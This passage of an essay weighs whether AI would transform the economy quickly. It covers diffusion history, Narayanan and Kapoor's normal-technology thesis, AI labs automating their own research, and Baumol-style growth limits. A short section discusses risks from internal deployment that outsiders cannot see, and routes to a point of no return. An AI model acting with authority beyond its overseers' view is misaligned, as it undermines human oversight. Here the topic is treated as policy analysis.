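Simultaneous invention mainly affects who leads. If three companies make every advance on the same day, none of them gets ahead, but AI improves as fast as if one company had made them all. Fortnow wrote that if the proofs in OpenAI's October release held up, theoretical computer science had progressed more in 24 hours than in the previous three decades. That would be just as true if Anthropic had also released the same proofs that evening.

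More rivals can even mean faster progress. Suppose a project working alone would need 12 months on average to make some discovery, with the same chance of success in every month. If several projects work on it independently, the average times are:

| Projects | Wait for the first success | Further wait for the second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | – |
| 2 | 6 months | 12 months |
| 4 | 3 months | 4 months |
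| 10 | 1.2 months | 1.3 months |

Adding projects brings the discovery forward and shortens the winner's lead. It brings the discovery forward by less if all the projects use the same methods, because they will then tend to succeed or fail together. Separate projects also duplicate some work, which one combined project could avoid.

Competition also affects how cautious a company can be. A company two years ahead of its rivals could spend six months testing a new system and still release it first, but a company three months ahead would lose its lead. Yudkowsky thought policy might determine which situation arises, for instance by giving a responsible project enough money, computing power and talented researchers to stay well ahead. Close rivals make such a lead less likely and give every company a reason to hurry.

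## Why new technologies take years or decades to spread

However many companies have a powerful AI, it changes jobs, prices and output only when people put it to work. The objection from slow diffusion runs:

1. People have usually taken years or decades to adopt an important technology and learn to use it well.
2. AI will spread in much the same way.
3. So the economy will change slowly, even if AI improves quickly.

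The evidence for the first premise comes mostly from farms and factories. Economists who study how technologies spread follow Joseph Schumpeter in separating three stages. Invention produces a new idea or method, innovation turns it into something people can buy or use, and diffusion is its spread among possible users.

### Hybrid corn

Hybrid corn is the standard example of diffusion. Breeders produce it by crossing inbred lines, and it yields about 15 to 20% more than ordinary corn. G. H. Shull suggested the method in 1908, but the seed was expensive and the wrong size for farmers' planting machines. Donald Jones solved these problems in 1918, and companies began to sell hybrids in Iowa in the 1920s. Iowa farmers planted them on 6% of their corn land in 1935 and on 90% in 1940.

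Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, his doctoral thesis in economics, collected the share of corn land under hybrids, year by year, for 31 states and 132 smaller districts. Nearly everywhere, adoption followed an S-shaped curve. It was slow at first, fastest around the midpoint and slow again near the end. He fitted a logistic curve to each area:

*P* = *K* / (1 + *e*^(−(*a* + *bt*)))

Here *P* is the share of land planted with hybrids in year *t*, and *K* is the ceiling at which adoption levels off. Growth is proportional both to the share already reached and to the gap left to the ceiling, so it is slow when either is small. The constant *a* moves the curve earlier or later, and *b* sets its speed. Adoption takes about 4.4/*b* years to go from 10% to 90% of the ceiling. Griliches could then describe adoption in each state by when it started, how fast it grew and where it levelled off.

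| State | Reached 10% of its ceiling | Years from 10% to 90% of ceiling | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 4.3 | 100% |
| New York | 1939 | 12.2 | 95% |
| Kansas | 1940 | 9.8 | 94% |
| Texas | 1944 | 8.0 | 78% |
| Alabama | 1948 | 8.6 | 80% |

Alabama's farmers started planting hybrid corn twelve years after Iowa's, mainly because breeders had to develop hybrids separately for each region, and good ones for the South appeared only in the mid-1940s. Seed companies went first to the places where they expected the most profit, so a method from Connecticut spread first in Iowa.

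Once farmers could buy suitable seed, how quickly they adopted it depended largely on how much they stood to gain. A 20% increase in yield adds ten bushels an acre on land that yields fifty, but only four on land that yields twenty. Farmers also notice a large difference sooner than a small one. In Griliches's regressions, a measure of the gain per acre and the average acreage of corn per farm together explained between 57% and 69% of the variation in the speed of adoption.

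Farmers still adopted hybrid corn gradually, even though it was profitable. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) reports that almost no Iowa farmer planted hybrids on all his corn land the first time he tried them. Even in the best corn country in America, a seed that raised yields by up to a fifth and needed no new equipment took more than four years to go from 10% to 90% adoption.

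### Profit or neighbours?

The sociologist Everett Rogers was the son of an Iowa farmer who refused to plant hybrid corn until the drought of 1936 withered his crop and left a neighbour's hybrids standing. In *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), Rogers sorted people by when they adopt. The first 2.5% are innovators, who can afford a failure and have contacts outside their community. Next come the early adopters (13.5%), whom their neighbours respect and copy, then the early majority (34%), the late majority (34%) and the laggards (16%). Rogers got these percentages by assuming that adoption dates follow a bell curve and cutting it at one and two standard deviations from the average, not by measuring them.

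He also listed the features that help an innovation spread: a clear advantage over what it replaces, a good fit with people's habits and values, simplicity, the chance to try it on a small scale, and results that other people can see. Hybrid corn did well on the last two, since a farmer could try it in one field and his neighbours could see the crop.

Several sociologists thought Griliches had overstated the importance of profit. Lowell Brandner and Murray Straus reported in 1959 that farmers in Kansas adopted hybrid sorghum faster where they were already familiar with hybrid corn, even though sorghum was less profitable there. Eugene Havens and Rogers argued in 1961 that farmers adopted hybrid corn largely through contact with farmers who already had.

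Griliches accepted that personality and education might determine which farmers adopt hybrid corn first. He doubted that they vary enough between regions to explain why Iowa adopted it faster than Alabama, and an index of living standards had added nothing useful to his comparison of states. He admitted that the effects of poverty and poor corn are hard to separate because the two usually occur together. His best counterexample was the western edge of the Corn Belt, where adoption was slow and corn grew poorly, although the farmers were not especially poor.

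He was probably right about regions, and the sociologists were probably right about individual farmers. The profit explanation is also compatible with learning from neighbours, because a farmer has to find out that hybrids are profitable before he can act on it.

### The Bass model

In 1969 the marketing scholar Frank Bass put the influence of other users into a formula. Let *F*(*t*) be the share of eventual users who have adopted a product by year *t*. Bass assumed that someone who has not yet adopted does so at a yearly rate of

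*p* + *qF*(*t*).

The first parameter, *p*, covers people who adopt independently, for example after seeing an advertisement. The second, *q*, covers imitation, which grows with the number of users. If nobody has adopted at the start, the solution is

*F*(*t*) = (1 − *e*^(−(*p*+*q*)*t*)) / (1 + (*q*/*p*)*e*^(−(*p*+*q*)*t*)).

*A Meta-Analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models* (Sultan, Farley and Lehmann, 1990) found average values of *p* = 0.03 and *q* = 0.38. With these values, eventual users who haven't yet adopted do so at a rate of 3% a year at launch and 22% a year once half of all eventual users have adopted.

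| Years after launch | Average values | *q* doubled | *p* doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 4% | 7% |
| 2 | 9% | 13% | 16% |
| 5 | 33% | 66% | 52% |
| 10 | 81% | 99% | 92% |

Doubling *q* makes little difference in the first year, when there is hardly anyone to imitate, but it doubles the share of eventual users who have adopted after five years. The time until half of them have adopted falls from 6.5 years to 4.2. Doubling both parameters would halve the original time.

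A good fit to the Bass curve does not prove that people imitate one another. If people buy when the price falls below a personal limit, regardless of what others do, and most of those limits lie near the middle of the range, a steady fall in price also produces an S-curve. The Bass model also counts each user once, whether they use the product all day or once a year.

### Electric motors in factories

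In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David (1989) replied in *Computer And Dynamo* that economists should be patient, because electricity had also taken decades to raise productivity. Edison invented his light bulb in 1879. By the turn of the century, only 3% of American homes used electric lighting and electric motors supplied less than 5% of factories' mechanical power, according to Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*.

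Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes how factories ran their machines before they had electric motors. A single steam engine or water wheel turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.

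Manufacturers began using electric motors in the 1880s, at first only to replace the steam engine. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, two motors in the basement drove 1,700 looms through the old shafts and belts. Firms later adopted "group drive", which gave each cluster of machines its own motor and a short shaft. They could remove all the shafts only when they switched to "unit drive", in which every machine had its own motor.

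Most of the benefit came from this last step. Without heavy shafts overhead, a factory could be a light, single-storey building. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work instead of along a shaft, and alter one department without shutting down the rest. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) estimates that electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. Over the same decade, manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by more than 5% a year, after about thirty years of growth below 1% a year.

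David and Wright attribute the delay largely to old factories that still worked. Suppose a steam-driven mill costs $100 a day to run, while an electric one would cost $80 a day to run and another $30 a day in interest and wear on the new plant. A firm that needs a new mill should choose electricity if a steam mill would cost as much to build, but a firm that already owns a steam mill saves $10 a day by keeping it. If mills last forty years and wear out at an even rate, half the industry's mills will still run on steam after twenty years, even if every new mill is electric.

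Electric factories also depended on other changes. Manufacturers needed cheap power from large central stations, and the price of that power fell substantially only after about 1914. They adopted new equipment for moving materials and copied Henry Ford's assembly methods. They also valued reliable workers who stayed for years more highly, because a disruption could do more damage in an electrified plant.

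In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) compare the dynamo with a simpler technology, the light bulb. Better lighting made people more productive as it spread, but its direct effect on growth ended once every workplace had it. The dynamo led to further inventions, each of which also had to spread, so its effects took longer to arrive and lasted longer.

Electrification was only one cause of the 1920s boom. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and hourly industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Firms therefore had a strong reason to use labour better just when they could afford new plants. The case is good evidence that reorganisation takes time, but the delay of about forty years was not fixed. Cheaper power or more expensive labour might have shortened it.

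### The productivity J-curve

Reorganising a firm costs money before it brings any in. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) explains how this can make a useful technology look harmful in the statistics.

A hypothetical firm has 100 employees who produce 100 units a year. It buys a new technology, and ten of them spend two years redesigning procedures and training the others. Output drops to 90 units a year, so measured productivity falls by 10%. The new procedures and skills are valuable, but statisticians mostly don't count them as output. In the third year, everyone returns to ordinary work and the firm produces 115 units. Statisticians count the extra output but not the procedures and skills that helped to produce it, so they credit the whole gain to productivity, even though part of it is a return on the earlier investment. On a graph, measured productivity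 dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimate that American productivity in 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figures implied, after adjusting for hidden investment connected with computer hardware and software.

Weak productivity growth is therefore poor evidence that a new technology is useless. It isn't a sign of a coming boom either, because firms see the same dip in productivity when they reorganise around a technology that never raises it.

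### How long countries have waited

Technologies have spread even more slowly between countries. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that, on average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. Because early records are often missing, they inferred adoption dates from the shape of each country's later growth in use. They date the invention of steam and motor ships to a 1788 patent and estimate that the United States adopted them in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959.

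The lags have shortened steadily. In the 2008 version of the study, Comin and Hobijn calculate that the lag fell by 4.3 years for each decade later that a technology was invented. This trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so it did not begin with computers. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo for the World Intellectual Property Organization, extended the work to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years.

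| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

These averages are a poor guide to the countries where a takeoff would probably begin, because they give Nigeria as much weight as the United States. They also include years in which the technology was not yet worth adopting. The first silicon solar cell dates from 1954, but for decades solar power was far too expensive for ordinary electricity supply. A technology that improves quickly would become worth adopting sooner.

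The newest figures probably exaggerate the speed-up. The 4G data stop in 2023, so the longest lag they can include is 14 years. They also count everyone who lives within reach of a network, whether or not they use it.

### First use and full use

Iowa's farmers could sow hybrid seed with the planters they already owned, and most of the switch to it took about five years. Factory owners needed new buildings to get the full benefit of electric motors, so that change took more than forty years. Software that runs on phones and computers people already have is more like hybrid seed in this respect. According to Fink and colleagues, ChatGPT had roughly 500 million monthly users by mid-2023, less than a year after its release.

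Counting users makes diffusion look more complete than it is. A count of electricity users would have included the Taftville mill even while its motors were still turning the old shafts. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito) found that technologies no longer follow the logistic curve once the measure includes how heavily people use them. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2013) reports that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopt technologies but have fallen further behind in how widely they eventually use them. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use the technologies they have adopted about 53% as intensively as advanced economies.

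Generative AI showed the same gap in its first years. According to figures cited in *AI as Normal Technology*, 40% of American adults used it, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

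## Whether slow adoption would slow the development of AI

AI could spread slowly and still improve quickly, unless its developers depend on what they learn from its users. The best-known argument that they do is in *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet and expect its economic effects to take decades. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

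1. AI brings benefits and harms when people use it, not when developers build it.
2. Safety, habit, organisation and law limit how quickly people can put it to use.
3. So its effects will arrive gradually, even if AI itself improves quickly.
4. Developers need experience from real use to make AI good at most valuable work.
5. So slow adoption also slows the improvement of AI.

The first three steps concern the economy, and Narayanan and Kapoor think they hold however fast AI methods improve. The last two matter more for a fast takeoff in capability. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish methods, such as a new way of training language models, from applications, such as a tool that drafts legal documents, and apply the fourth step mainly to applications. Methods face other limits, such as the cost of computing and researchers' tendency to cluster around popular ideas.

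In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor used their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, to extend the thesis to AI that improves itself. They argue that many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. They therefore doubt that self-improvement would lead to superintelligence. They concede in a footnote that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. In a May 2025 essay, they had already allowed that self-improving AI might have some sudden effects even if it spread slowly.

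### Limits set by safety

The evidence for the second step is strongest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about fifty cases where machine learning was used to make decisions about people by predicting their future, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most of the systems used decades-old statistical methods. Newer methods are harder to check, as hospitals found with a tool from the software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, which meant the doctor already suspected an infection.

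Drug trials are slower still. On 9 September 2026, Insilico Medicine gave rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that the company found with AI, to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial. According to *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (September 2026), the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well. Better AI might find the next drug in an afternoon, but doctors would still have to wait to see whether patients' lungs deteriorated more slowly. The wait also supports the fourth step, because an AI that needs to learn which drugs work in people has to wait years to find out whether each prediction was right.

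A pilot in Utah has much shorter delays. Since 5 October 2026, an AI from Nolla Health has been able to issue new acne prescriptions there without a doctor's visit, choosing only from a short list of skin treatments. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

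How long these stages last depends on the number of patients. With 50 new patients a day, the AI would complete the first stage in two days and the second in ten. Acne creams are a low-risk case and Utah is only one state, but the pilot shows that a safety limit need not last for years if mistakes show up quickly and do little harm.

### Any use and heavy use

According to Eurostat, 20% of EU firms with at least ten employees used some form of AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. The share rose quickly, but it includes firms that use AI for only one small task as well as those that use it throughout the business.

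More detailed figures usually make adoption look shallower. The newsletter cites an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors said they used AI, but many of these uses were routine, such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. Nearly a year after ChatGPT began offering models that reason at length, less than 1% of its users used them on any given day.

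The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) objects to some of these measures. It argues that surveys of adults leave out firms that connect AI directly to their own software and probably miss the heaviest users. It also considers the personal computer a worse comparison for AI than social media, search engines and smartphones, which took years rather than decades to spread. The first objection is good because a company could send millions of requests to an AI without any employee opening a chatbot.

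Spending on AI covers both business and personal use. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue had reached $100 billion a year, already more than the forecasters in Todd's review had expected by the end of the year. This suggests that people are taking up AI unusually quickly, but the revenue was still less than 0.1% of world output. Revenue is only a rough guide to use, because the price of a given task can fall while people use AI more.

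### When AI becomes worth hiring

Narayanan and Kapoor distrust tests of AI that don't resemble real work. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the American bar exam, but a lawyer's job isn't answering exam questions. The Remote Labor Index is harder to dismiss because it tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's.

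Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, when the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3% in November 2026, compared with about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

An AI agent that fails on most projects can still be worth trying. Suppose a freelancer charges $500 for a project, while an AI attempt costs $20 plus $100 worth of the client's time to check the result. If the attempt fails, the client hires the freelancer.

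| Success rate | Average cost of trying AI first | Compared with $500 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (best agent, October 2025) | $608 | $108 more |
| 21% (GPT-6 Astra) | $515 | $15 more |
| 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2) | $414 | $86 less |

At these invented prices, AI becomes worth trying at a success rate of 24%. A client who ignored AI in 2025 was therefore acting sensibly, but might have good reason to switch a year later. Some of what looks like slow adoption may be clients sensibly waiting for a better product, and that wait could end quickly. Griliches found that farmers likewise adopted hybrid corn fastest where they had the most to gain.

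The table also supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because checking makes up most of the cost of using AI. They call the underlying problem the "capability-reliability gap". If clients knew in advance which projects the agent would get right, they could skip the checks and the failed attempts. Freelance projects are also unusually easy to hand over, since the client has written down what the work should achieve, while many jobs inside organisations depend on unwritten knowledge.

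### The company that adopts its own AI

The most serious objection to the fifth step is that an AI company can use its systems to automate its own research without waiting for anyone else to adopt them. Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at the foundation Open Philanthropy, raised this with Narayanan in a published conversation (*Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, April 2025). She fears that companies will apply AI almost entirely to building better AI, and that the rest of the world will feel few effects until very late.

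Cotra thinks she and Narayanan are asking different questions. AI may take a long time to replace every job, because that depends on the most cautious adopters, such as hospitals and law firms. She wants to know where the first explosive consequences could occur, and a single adopter may be enough to cause them.

Few organizations could adopt AI more easily than an AI company, also because its employees understand the tools, most of their work already happens on computers, and a failed experiment wastes computing time rather than injuring a patient. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) reports that America's leading AI laboratories have begun automating large parts of their research and engineering. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work the previous month.

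Some observers see this as the start of Good's feedback loop, while others see people using ordinary tools, according to *When AI Builds AI* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that the self-improvement is real but does not lead to a fast takeoff. On any of these views, the company did not have to wait for hospitals or law firms to adopt AI.

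### What the company still needs from outside

Defenders of the normal-technology view can reply that every company depends on outside revenue, chips, data and users, and that slow adoption might restrict all of them.

AI companies need revenue, but they can earn enough long before AI has reached most of the economy, as OpenAI and Anthropic have. Investors can also pay for some research in advance. Slow adoption can still slow research without stopping it, because the effect of slower revenue growth accumulates. If a company spends a fixed share of its revenue on computing, its computing budget grows 27-fold in three years when revenue triples annually, but only about 3.4-fold when revenue grows by 50% a year.

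Chips come from factories that an AI company cannot speed up by changing how its own staff work. The supply of chips may severely limit self-improvement, but slow adoption doesn't cause that limit. In the short run, slow adoption could help AI research, because computers that customers aren't using are available for experiments.

The need for data from real-world use is a stronger reply. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became better than any human at chess after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving, which produced better data. That loop took over two decades because each round had to happen on real roads, where errors could kill people. Narayanan generalised from this case in a talk at a World Bank conference, arguing that AI has finished learning from the internet and now has to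 learn by doing.

That is probably right about driving and medicine. AI research is more like chess, since a company can run an experiment and measure the result on its own computers. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how far skills learned in one kind of task carry over to another. Cotra suggests that an AI with ten million practice runs on video games might need only 10,000 examples of real legal work, instead of another ten million. If so, the outside world would slow development much less.

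Narayanan agreed that such transfer would count against his view. He said the most convincing evidence would be a real-world skill, such as driving or planning a wedding, that developers had produced wholly or mostly in a laboratory. The rise in the Remote Labor Index might be an example, but companies reveal too little about their training for outsiders to tell whether the models became more capable in general or developers trained them on many similar projects.

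Feedback from users is valuable because developers don't foresee every failure. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, released in 2023, behaved erratically in long conversations, which the developers had apparently not expected anyone to have. But they learned of the problem within days of the release. In the newsletter's own words, "deployment is not diffusion", meaning that a product can reach millions of people long before they use it well. Developers can therefore get a great deal of feedback from deployment alone. Slow adoption would delay only feedback about work that early users don't do, or that organisations won't let developers see.

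A further reply is that current systems are not good enough at research. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) describes a test in which Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues gave AI agents the main questions of two unpublished AI papers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing and AI model access. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents proposed some impressive ideas but abandoned them on the basis of poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and left more than half of their budget for AI models unspent.

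Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. The result is still a reason not to infer research ability from performance on tasks with clear right answers, but it is weak evidence about the effects of slow adoption. Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that more targeted training and better software around the models might overcome such weaknesses, and a company could do both without waiting for the rest of the economy to adopt AI.

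The replies therefore leave a weaker version of the fifth step. Slow adoption can reduce a company's budget and keep AI from mastering some kinds of work, but it does little to prevent companies from automating AI research. Narayanan told Cotra that he would substantially change his views if AI companies were rapidly letting their own systems lead teams, make purchasing decisions and move large sums of money. Anthropic's figure only partly meets this test, because it covers research and development and people still supervised the work.

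### Could AI speed up its own adoption?

Manufacturers had to reorganise around electric motors, but Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a sympathetic analysis of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, suggests that AI might adapt itself to the job. A sufficiently capable system could read a firm's records, learn its procedures and use its existing software.

On a small scale, people have already changed how they use AI without learning anything new. Few people used ChatGPT's reasoning models when they had to select them from a menu. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it had the software choose for them, and use of reasoning models rose dramatically among ChatGPT's millions of users.

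AI may also reduce the work of building products. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that social media recommendation systems still needed roughly a million lines of hand-written code around the AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that AI now writes much of this kind of code, including about 90% of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

Other delays have little to do with a shortage of skilled work. According to the newsletter, air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the harm from failing to modernise it is obvious. An AI could write an excellent plan for replacing it, but governments would still have to agree to the plan and pay for it. AI is therefore likely to speed up adoption most inside firms that can decide for themselves, and least where many parties have to agree or the law has to change.

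Competition might force cautious adopters to move faster. Second Thoughts describes how start-ups, lightly regulated countries or firms that ignore the rules, as Uber ignored taxi laws, might overtake more careful rivals. This would take time unless their advantage was very large. If early adopters have 5% of a market and grow by 30% a year relative to everyone else, they need about eleven years to reach half of it. If they double in relative size every year, they need a little over four.

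Rushing to deploy AI can also hurt a company. Narayanan and Kapoor compare companies that developed self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence in California and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Social media companies had no such reason to be careful, because it is much harder to prove that a recommendation system harmed someone than that a car did. Competition is therefore more likely to produce reckless adoption where harm is hard to trace.

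### Dangers that don't wait for adoption

The same delays that hold back AI's benefits may do little to limit its dangers. A hospital has to test a system, train its staff and satisfy regulators before patients gain anything, whereas a criminal has to do none of this. Narayanan and Kapoor accept in a May 2026 essay that attackers can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. Their case for safety therefore depends on the separate claim that defenders can gain as much from AI as attackers do.

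There is a reasonable precedent in computer security. Automated tools have long been far better than unaided people at finding certain software flaws. Anyone could download these tools, and they became a standard part of defence, partly because defenders know their own systems better than attackers do. In biology, an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can hinder attacks in ways that don't depend on controlling AI.

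But slow adoption can increase the danger, because defences have to spread too. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in internet cryptography while testing unreleased models. Newer standards without these weaknesses already exist, and both companies plan to switch to them in the first half of 2027. Everyone else who relies on the vulnerable methods will also have to switch, and an attacker who rediscovered the weaknesses could start with whoever was slowest.

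Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis. This is a large omission in an argument against fast takeoff, because several of Kokotajlo's routes to a point of no return involve military or political power, and a government can use AI without waiting for the private economy to reorganise.

Slow adoption is least reassuring about systems that AI companies use internally. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a dangerously unreliable AI would fail in minor roles long before anyone trusted it with important ones. This may be true of careful customers, but a company in a hurry to automate its research might give a new system important work within days of training it. Outsiders would then see few of the early failures that are supposed to warn them. Cotra proposed that companies disclose how they use AI internally and how much authority they give it. Narayanan strongly supported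 this and considered it a much lighter intervention than restricting the release of open models.

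## How the slowest tasks limit economic growth

Even if every firm adopted AI at once, many economists would expect output to grow only modestly. Their reasoning goes back to William Baumol, who observed in 1967 that industries with fast-rising productivity often shrink as a share of the economy. Applied to AI, it has four steps:

1. People want many different things, and making each one takes many tasks, so more of one task rarely makes up for a shortage of another.
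2. AI will improve some tasks enormously and others very little.
3. So the tasks that improve least will limit total output.
4. So the economy may grow modestly even with AI that is superhuman at many tasks.

Economists call the effect Baumol's cost disease. Suppose a worker can make ten shirts or give ten haircuts in a day, and then a new machine raises shirt output to a hundred but doesn't speed up haircuts. Barbers' wages have to keep up with factory wages, or the barbers will leave for the factory. A haircut used to cost as much as one shirt and now costs as much as ten. If people keep buying equal numbers of each, haircuts rise from half of their spending to ten elevenths. Further progress in making shirts then hardly matters to the economy as a whole.

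Farming similarly shrank from about half of GDP to a couple of percent because better methods made food so cheap, according to a passage quoted in *On not feeling the AGI*. Computing is a more extreme case. Economic growth did not speed up between 1943 and 2016, although the fastest computers became more than a hundred billion times faster, as Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) calculate in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*.

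### The elasticity of substitution

Economists usually describe this dependence between tasks with the following production function:

*Y* = (*α*₁*X*₁^((*σ*−1)/*σ*) + *α*₂*X*₂^((*σ*−1)/*σ*) + …)^(*σ*/(*σ*−1))

*Y* is total output. *X*₁ is how much of the first task gets done, *X*₂ how much of the second, and so on. Each *α* is a task's weight, and the weights add up to 1. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily one task can replace another. If *σ* is below 1, every task is essential and the scarce ones limit output. If *σ* is above 1, plenty of one task can make up for having none of another.

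With two equally weighted tasks and *σ* = 0.5, the exponents become −1 and the formula reduces to *Y* = 1/(0.5/*X*₁ + 0.5/*X*₂). *X*₁ and *X*₂ both start at 1, so output is also 1. If the first task becomes ten times as productive and the second stays the same, output is 1/(0.05 + 0.5), or about 1.8.

| Productivity of the first task | Total output | First task's share of spending |
|---|---|---|
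| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 9% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1% |
| Unlimited | 2 | 0% |

Output cannot more than double, however much the first task improves. If productivity in that task rises tenfold every decade, output grows by 82% in the first decade, 9% in the second and less than 1% in the third. Economic growth can therefore slow even if the machines keep improving at the same rate.

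The result depends heavily on *σ*. A tenfold improvement in the first task multiplies output by 3.2 at *σ* = 1 and by 4.3 at *σ* = 2, and in both cases further improvement in that task can raise output without limit. Aghion and colleagues consider a value below 1 the natural choice, partly because above 1 their model produces explosive growth from accumulating machines alone, without any automation.

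### Automating goods and automating ideas

In their model, people do some tasks and machines do the rest, and automation moves tasks from people to machines. Each newly automated task increases the share of income that goes to the owners of machines. But as machines multiply, the things they make get cheaper and take up less of people's spending, which reduces that share.

In one simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. They eventually do nearly everything, yet output growth settles at about 2% a year, and workers still receive about two thirds of all income for the few tasks they have left. This may help explain why 150 years of automation have not made growth accelerate without limit. However, according to a footnote, if automation is fast enough compared with investment, nearly all income goes to the owners of machines and human labour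 stops holding back growth.

Research also consists of tasks, so the same formula applies to it. (The value of *σ* between researchers and computing power, both inputs to AI research, is a separate dispute.) If machines take over part of research only once, discoveries speed up for a while, but under standard assumptions the long-run growth rate stays the same. If they keep taking over more of it, a fixed number of researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, and long-run growth is permanently higher.

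Aghion and colleagues also describe four ways in which growth could explode.

| What happens | What else has to be true | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machines do every task in producing goods | Technology keeps improving | The growth rate rises without limit |
| Machines do every task in research | Existing ideas make new ones easier to find | Output becomes infinite by a definite date |
| Machines do only some tasks in each | *σ* is 1, and the automated shares are large enough | Output becomes infinite by a definite date |
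| AI improves its own intelligence without limit | It can also improve physical work without limit, or output doesn't require physical work | Output becomes infinite by a definite date |

The infinities mean the equations no longer describe a real economy, but the growth before that point may still be informative. That growth can start slowly. Suppose the stock of ideas, *A*, grows at a yearly rate of 2% × √*A*, starting from *A* = 1. It becomes infinite after 100 years, but its growth rate is only 4% after 50 years and takes 90 years to reach 20%.

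For the third route, suppose machines do half the tasks in both production and research, and existing ideas help moderately in finding new ones. Growth then explodes if a 1% increase in ideas raises output by more than about half a percent. Complete automation is therefore necessary only if *σ* is below 1.

The fourth route is closest to Good's intelligence explosion. Aghion and colleagues think it uncontroversial that output requires physical tasks, so the question is whether a superintelligence could greatly improve those too. They doubt it in some cases, such as power stations, which have become only modestly more efficient. Thermodynamics limits how much electricity anyone can get from a given amount of heat. This limit on efficiency doesn't restrict how many power stations machines could build.

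They also raise a problem with incentives. If an AI produces new products so quickly that each one becomes obsolete immediately, nobody can profit from developing them. If the last stage of research still needs people, firms would have no reason to pay for it, and innovation could slow or stop.

### How high is the ceiling?

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, put numbers on the argument. In the March 2026 draft, which they mark as preliminary, they use *σ* = 0.3. They first ask what would happen if AI did some of today's tasks with infinite productivity and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share *s* of spending, output rises by a factor of

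(1/(1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*)).

Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so at *σ* = 0.5 infinitely productive software would raise output by about 2%. If cognitive work makes up a third of the economy, doing all of it with infinite productivity would raise output by only 18% at *σ* = 0.3.

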